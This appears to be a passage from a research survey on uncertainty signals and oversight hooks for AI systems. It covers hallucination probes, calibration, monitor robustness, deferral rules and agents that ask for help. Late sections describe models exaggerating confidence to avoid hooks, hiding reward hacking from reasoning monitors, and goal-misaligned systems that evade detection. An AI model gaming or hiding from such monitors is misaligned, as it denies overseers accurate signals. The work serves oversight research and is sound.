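Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean Paris, and 1.09 if four mean Naples, three mean Rome and three mean Berlin. The probe learns to predict from one hidden state whether this entropy is high or low. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none, since the hidden state at the end of the question works nearly as well.

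The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. Some of these predictions may have been easy, because one of the four datasets, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for varied answers. To check whether the probes relied on such cues, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although the probe had not been trained on such passages.

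On familiar datasets, these probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on marked answers. On new datasets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on marked answers may learn which topics are hard in one dataset, which does not help on others. Sampling ten answers still worked better than the probe. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to sample that needs 41% fewer answers on average. Both methods miss a mistake that the model makes every time, because its semantic entropy is zero.

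### Unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that the network computes without any labels for correctness. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, but not on LeBron James.

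The features found in the base model also affected the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question, even though the base model was never trained to refuse. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The network distinguished known names from unknown ones, but its answers to a direct question did not show this well. When the researchers asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

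A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong, so the researchers searched a chat model for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, so a monitor would have to read it at a fixed point in the conversation.

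### The same probe before and after post-training

Few studies apply the same probe before and after post-training, and those that do mostly test something other than the chance of an error. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its post-trained Instruct version. They tested each probe on a topic that it had not trained on:

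| Topic | Base model | Instruct, its own probe | Instruct, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the Instruct model as a newly trained probe did. The same was true for a version with only supervised fine-tuning, but that version came from a different developer's pipeline, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of Instruct's preference training. The probes were tested for accuracy on statements written by other people, not for calibration on the model's own answers. They also use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE, so they may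 partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the name-and-task test at four training stages of OLMo-2-7B. Probe accuracy rose from 79% in the base model to 95% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In a related model trained with GRPO on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 86% to 71%. A probe refitted at each step fell only to 79%, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The remaining drop could mean that the model lost information or that the information became harder for a linear probe to read. Some of the data and code behind these figures are not public.

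Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often probes degrade in this way, using probes for harmful requests, private data, high stakes and refusals in two chat models. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of 43% of the unchanged probes by at least 0.05. Quantisation, which stores the network's numbers with less precision, did so for only 2%. Probes for private data were the most fragile and probes for refusals the least.

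Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. None of the probes measured uncertainty, but an error probe also depends on where the network keeps its information, so an engineer should test it again after every round of training.

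These results make it likely that much of the information survives post-training, but they don't show whether calibration does. Nobody appears to have fitted an error probe at each training stage, from base model to reinforcement learning, and reported both its AUROC and its ECE.

### Probes on models trained by reinforcement learning

The closest evidence on calibration comes from finished models. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, reading the hidden state between a reasoning model's chain-of-thought and its answer. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

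| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions against 0.812 for stated confidence. It had the advantage of 10,000 marked questions, but rescaling the stated confidence on those questions would probably not have closed the gap, because the error in stated confidence differed so much between test sets. On SimpleQA, always reporting 7% would have given a lower ECE than the probe's, though nobody could choose that number without marking some SimpleQA answers first. On mathematics, the probe's ranking transferred but its probabilities did not, as in the arithmetic test by Kadavath and colleagues.

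The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, and picking the answer with the highest score was hardly better than a majority vote. An overseer could use the probe to decide which questions need a person, but not to choose between conflicting answers.

Many overseers see only a model's text. To give them the probe's estimate, Xi and colleagues substituted it for the confidence stated in the model's own reasoning, then fine-tuned the base checkpoint on the edited text. On unfamiliar test sets, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that its own calibration training mainly changed the late layers, and suggests that such training teaches a model to express a signal that pretraining had already produced.

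A model's written reasoning can leave out information that affects its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removed news articles from the prompts of a forecasting model trained by reinforcement learning. In 23% of the cases where this strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. Changes in the forecast had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the reading of a probe on the model's activations, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The paper warns that similar probe scores in differently trained models don't prove that training leaves the activations unchanged, because some of the questions used to train the probe overlapped with the reinforcement learning data.

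### Neurons that adjust confidence

If the information survives, some later part of the network must be turning it into overconfident output. Entropy neurons are an obvious candidate. Du and colleagues explain that these neurons hardly affect which token ranks first, but scale all the output scores up or down, much like a temperature. A single temperature largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model, so a change in these neurons could have caused that kind of miscalibration. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) also describes token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. When a model is less sure, its output tends to be closer to those frequencies.

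Du and colleagues identified the ten strongest candidates for entropy neurons in base and post-trained models and found largely the same ones, with similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' outgoing weights, and a neuron can still be active more or less often after training even if those weights don't change. Recording the neurons' activity on the same prompts in both models would be a better test.

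### When there is nothing to read

No probe can separate two situations that produce the same hidden state. Two experiments with agents that are not language models show the difference between missing and unused information. The CoinRun agent's internal features apparently did not represent the coin. In the slippery-floor experiment, the image features held a trace of the change, but the predictors did not use it. A probe could have helped only in the second case.

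Language models have similar gaps. In a test where objects move between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha used a linear probe to read an object's location from the hidden state. The probe found the starting place in 54% to 87% of cases, but the current place in at most 29%. A more complex probe might have found more, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent. But a more complex probe is also more likely to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state.

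Errors that the network treats as facts are even harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. If so, a well-learned myth would look much like a well-learned fact. Armstrong and colleagues found some support for this. The direction they found for correct answers to school science questions also worked on other factual subjects, but it failed on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they examined, the science and TruthfulQA directions were nearly at right angles.

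A new direction, fitted to fifty TruthfulQA questions, picked the true answer 72% to 81% of the time. It may have captured knowledge that the models' output did not show, or just the style of that test's false answers. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its authors have become more doubtful about the first explanation. Testing the same direction on misconceptions from another source, with true and false answers written in the same style, would help decide between the two explanations.

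## Which oversight hooks can each kind of system support?

An oversight hook is a point in a system where a signal can trigger a stop, a request for help or a human review. Suppose a wrong decision costs £500, a review costs £25, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, acting alone costs £500 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than £25 whenever p is below 95%. With L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of a call, the system should call a human when

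$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability h, a call reduces the expected cost of errors by L(h − p), so it is worthwhile when

$$h - p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the reviewer is right 97% of the time, the confidence threshold for handing over a case falls from 95% to 92%. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the rule for any measure of loss: the system should hand over a case when its expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of consulting the reviewer.

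### Calibrated probabilities or just a ranking

A hook that applies this rule directly needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. The system acts alone at an average cost of £100 per answer, when a review would have cost £25. Small errors near the threshold matter much less. If 94% of the answers were right, acting alone would cost £30 instead of £25.

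A good ranking is enough if the overseer fixes the number of reviews instead. A team that can check 30 of every 100 cases takes the 30 with the lowest confidence, however high those confidence values are. With signal A from the first section, which gave 99% to right answers and 95% to wrong ones, the team would catch every error. A good ranking is also enough if the overseer has cases already marked right or wrong and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on them. But both methods depend on new cases resembling the old ones. For example, a team with a fixed quota still checks only 30 cases on a day when 60 are wrong.

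A hook that chooses between several answers to one question needs a signal that ranks those answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that methods with good overall calibration often rank them poorly. A signal can be calibrated across questions just by recognising which questions are hard.

### When low confidence is a bad reason to call

A confidence threshold ignores how well the helper would do on the same case. Here are two cases with the costs above:

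| Case | System right | Reviewer right | Saving from fewer errors | Worth £25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred X-ray | 60% | 62% | £10 | No |
| Clear X-ray of a rare injury | 80% | 99% | £95 | Yes |

A confidence threshold would send the blurred X-ray first. Its uncertainty is largely aleatoric, so the reviewer can do little about it.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that confidence gives the best possible trade-off if it ranks cases in the same order as the system's advantage over the helper. This condition holds, for example, when the helper is equally reliable on every case. They then test three situations where it fails, using image classifiers as both system and helper.

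In one test, the helper was a larger network trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet and a varying share of the others. When it was trained on all the others too, using its confidence as well as the smaller network's made little difference. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of them, the confidence threshold wasted calls to the helper on non-dog pictures, and a rule that used both networks' confidence did much better. In another test, some classes had random labels, so neither network could predict them, but the confidence threshold still sent those images to the helper. In the third test, some classes had only a tenth as many training images as others, but all were equally common in the test images. The larger network did better than the smaller one on the rare classes, and the smaller network's confidence did not reflect this.

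The remedy is a small extra network that takes the first model's class probabilities as input and is trained on labelled examples to predict when the helper is likely to do better. It beat the confidence threshold in all three situations, although one version overfitted its training examples. An overseer could train a similar rule on past cases where the system's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer are known. Jitkrittum and colleagues did not test human reviewers. They leave out-of-distribution inputs to future work, and a rule trained on familiar cases may fail on those too.

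### What each kind of training offers

The following table summarises the signals available for a hook:

| Training | Built-in signal | What it tracks | What to add | When it arrives | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Class or token probabilities | Chance of being right on data like the training data | Novelty detector or ensemble | Before the action | High confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
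| Value-based | Action values; TD error | Expected return; surprise | Several value heads with fixed random parts | Values before, TD error after | Inflated values; surprise that never fades when outcomes are noisy |
| Policy-gradient | Policy entropy | How strongly training has favoured one action | Disagreement between policies or critics | Before the action | Low entropy in unfamiliar states |
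| Model-based | Observed residual | Error in the predicted next state | Several dynamics models, for an earlier warning | After the action | Models that agree while the physics has changed |
| Preference training | Token probabilities; reward score | A mixture of the earlier probabilities and raters' preferences | Recalibration, a probe or several reward models | After the answer, before its use | Overconfidence; biases that all reward models share |
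| Checkable rewards | Token probabilities; stated confidence | How consistently the model gives an answer; often little about errors | A reward for accurate confidence, or a probe | After the answer, before its use | Near-total certainty in almost every answer |

What a hook can do depends on when its signal arrives, as listed in the "when it arrives" column. A signal that arrives after the action can stop only the next one, so it suits actions that someone can undo. Even then it may be slow, as the residual was in OOD-RL-Bench. A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until someone reads it, which leaves time to compute several signals. There is no such time when the text is itself an action, such as a command to delete a file, unless the system holds the command until the check is complete.

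### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the signal's distribution. The engineer records the signal u on n familiar cases and sorts the values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the value in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 99 familiar cases and α = 5%, k is 95. A new familiar case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and triggering a false alarm. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 familiar cases.

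The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that exchangeability fails across the steps of an agent's run, because each step depends on earlier ones. An engineer can often avoid the problem by recording one number per run, such as its highest score, and treating whole runs as the cases. Further training or a change in the agent's tasks can also break exchangeability. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a useless signal can have a valid conformal threshold and still miss most errors.

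In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) try to guarantee the detection rate instead. They train five networks on transitions from the training environment to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. The networks should therefore reconstruct unfamiliar transitions badly. The engineer then measures the reconstruction errors on further familiar transitions and sets the threshold so that a share δ of them lies below it. The system raises an alarm when all five networks' errors reach the threshold.

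The paper claims that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. But the threshold comes entirely from familiar transitions, so the claim also needs the assumption that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones. An unfamiliar transition may produce a smaller error, for example if it leads to a state that is very easy to reconstruct. Even with that assumption, requiring all five errors to reach the threshold can reduce the detection rate. With δ = 5%, each network misses 5% of cases, and if no two networks miss the same case, the rate falls to 75%.

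By the same calculation, with δ = 5%, the alarm would go off on 75% to 95% of familiar transitions, far too many for a human supervisor to handle. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

The signal is more useful than this threshold. In four simulated control tasks, with altered physics, disturbed actions and rarely visited states, its overall AUROC was between 0.759 and 0.875. On altered versions of LunarLander it scored 0.762, compared with 0.648 for an ensemble of dynamics models, but on the four-legged robot Ant the scores were closer, at 0.814 and 0.799. An engineer could combine this signal with an ordinary conformal threshold that limits false alarms. The detector needs only recorded transitions, so it works with any kind of agent, but it too responds only after the action.

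### Agents that ask for help

Several experiments let an agent's own uncertainty decide when it asks for help. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the return. Besides the usual Q-value, their agent learns M, the expected square of the return, with the target

$$r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a').$$

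(The paper omits r from the middle term, apparently by mistake.) The variance is then M − Q². If an agent is equally likely to earn 10 or 0, Q is 5 and M is 50, so the variance is 25. The agent asks for help if the variance is above its threshold.

In a slippery grid with traps, Singi and colleagues' agent often moved in a random direction, while the expert's moves always worked. Of the five states with the highest estimated variance, 80% were also among the five with the highest true variance. The agent needed no expert calls during training, and it performed about as well as one that used about 70,000 training calls to learn by trial and error when to call the expert.

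In a grid with a risky shortcut, only 20% of the top five states matched, and the agent trained with the expert earned more. It headed for the shortcut because it had learned that help would be available there. The other agent had learned to act alone, so it took the long way round. If an engineer adds a hook after training, the agent can't have learned to take it into account when planning.

Variance worked as a trigger on the slippery grids because the expert could remove the randomness. A human whose moves slipped just as often would have been less useful there. In a third, more realistic grid, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and could mistake one place for another, while the expert saw everything. With a budget of more than two and up to eight calls to the expert, the variance-based agent did better than the one that had trained with the expert. But when an agent is certain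 to fail, its variance is zero, so variance never triggers a call to the expert.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) add Monte Carlo dropout to a PPO agent trained to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. When the total uncertainty is above a threshold, a language model receives the agent's proposed move and can replace it. On 8 × 8 maps like those in training, the agent earned an average reward of 0.79 alone, and none of the seven language models raised it. The largest model reviewed the move on 29% of steps but changed only about 0.5% of those moves.

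The results look much better on smaller 4 × 4 maps, where the agent earned a reward of zero alone and 0.95 with advice from either of the two largest language models. But it asked for help on 100% of the steps, so this shows that a good adviser helps, not that the agent can choose when to ask. The adviser's quality mattered a great deal, since the reward stayed at zero with a medium-sized model of 7 billion parameters.

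*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses policy entropy to trigger requests for help, but only during training. When entropy is high, a teacher model that understands images and text chooses the action, and the agent learns to imitate it. Across six environments, the agent made requests on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps, mostly early on. In a card-matching game, its score after training rose from 0.007 to 1.000, even though the teacher scored zero on its own. In a game where the agent must get through a gap in a strip of lava, the score fell from 0.945 to 0.688, because PPO could already solve that game and the teacher was poor at it.

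Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not predict whether the teacher will help. They also point out that imitating bad advice can make the agent more certain of a mistake, so it stops asking in similar situations. In all three studies, the helper was a program. None of them shows how people would respond to frequent requests, or how harmful a delay would be.

### Errors that build up over many steps

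A language-model agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching the web, running code and sending messages. If each step has a 2% chance of failing and the agent cannot recover, 64% of 50-step runs fail. So 98% confidence in each step can look reassuring even when the whole run is likely to fail.

Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step does not reliably give the chance that the run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* demonstrates this with two steps that depend on the same coin. If both succeed on heads, 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that each step succeeds given that all earlier ones did:

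$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1 \text{ succeeded}).$$

In tests on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, successes tended to occur together in both models, so multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimated how often longer runs stayed free of errors. An agent can still be overconfident if its confidence in single steps is too high.

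The conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate for late steps. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 are still error-free after 50 steps. The paper therefore recommends measuring calibration separately at different points in a run. In its experiments with four models, averaging over all points hid overconfidence that appeared late. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An overseer should compare any signal with this baseline, because a hook that checks every tenth step might work as well.

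Some uncertainty comes from outside the model. A search engine may return a page with false information, and no probe or token probability can be used to detect this in advance. Zhang and colleagues add that a single score at the end of a run comes too late to make an agent backtrack.

Whether to step in also depends on what happens if nobody does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adopts intervention advantage, the expected benefit of intervening now compared with letting the agent continue. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of opening the wrong file and a 10% chance of emailing the wrong person. If the first mistake costs £1 and the second £500, the expected losses are 10p and £50, so only the email justifies a £25 review. A single threshold on the probability of error for the whole run would treat both actions alike. Setting a threshold for each type of action would be better,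 with the strictest checks just before actions that nobody can undo.

### Does a signal survive being optimised?

Optimising a signal can make it better or worse, depending on the reward. RLCR rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to whether its answers are right, so a better score generally means a more accurate signal. A penalty for triggering a hook makes the signal less accurate, because the model can avoid the penalty by changing the signal.

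Even a small penalty can undo a good reward. Suppose a hook calls a human whenever stated confidence is below 95%, and training deducts 0.1 for each call. With RLCR's reward, an answer that has a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 for an honest report, or 0.39 after the deduction. Claiming 95% earns

$$0.7^2 - (0.95-0.7)^2 = 0.4275,$$

so the model does better to exaggerate. The same is true of every answer with a chance between about 63% and 95%, which includes many of the cases the hook should catch. An engineer who wants fewer calls should lower the threshold instead of penalising the calls in training.

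Training can put the same pressure on written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of actual hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

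A signal can also fail without the agent learning to manipulate it. If training penalises disagreement between dynamics models, as MOReL does, the agent favours plans on which the models agree. Some of those plans are safe, and others exploit an error that all the models share. Low disagreement is then weaker evidence of safety than it was on the recordings the engineer used to choose the threshold.

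### What to prepare during training

An engineer who wants reliable hooks should save checkpoints and training data before training ends. With an old checkpoint, the engineer can measure the same signal before and after a training stage, or run an earlier model beside the current one. A novelty detector needs examples of what the model saw in training, but PPO discards its experience and a replay buffer overwrites it. The engineer should also record fresh runs of the finished policy to set thresholds.

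Some signals should stay out of all training objectives, including the reward. A probe or separate detector that played no part in training gives the overseer an independent check. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the fewest alarms also optimises the signal, though more slowly, so at least one detector should play no part in choosing checkpoints either.

Engineers need to run a new calibration test on labeled cases after every training stage. Temperature scaling may repair the probabilities, but they also have to recheck the ranking, refit probes where necessary and recompute conformal thresholds. After deployment, reviewers label only the cases that a hook sends them, and those labels can't be used to estimate how many errors the hook misses. Reviewing a small random sample of the other cases provides that estimate. If a sample of 1,000 includes 20 errors, the system is wrong on about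 2% of the cases it handles alone, whatever its confidence.

The random sample is also the only check here that could catch a system confidently pursuing the wrong goal. Such a system can have high confidence about which action serves its goal, predict the result correctly and stay in familiar situations, so it triggers none of the hooks. The CoinRun agent that ran past the misplaced coin showed little sign of uncertainty until it reached the far wall. The coin's new position was at least unusual, but if a system's goal was already wrong in training, there may be nothing unusual to detect. The overseer then has to compare what the system achieved with what it was supposed to achieve.
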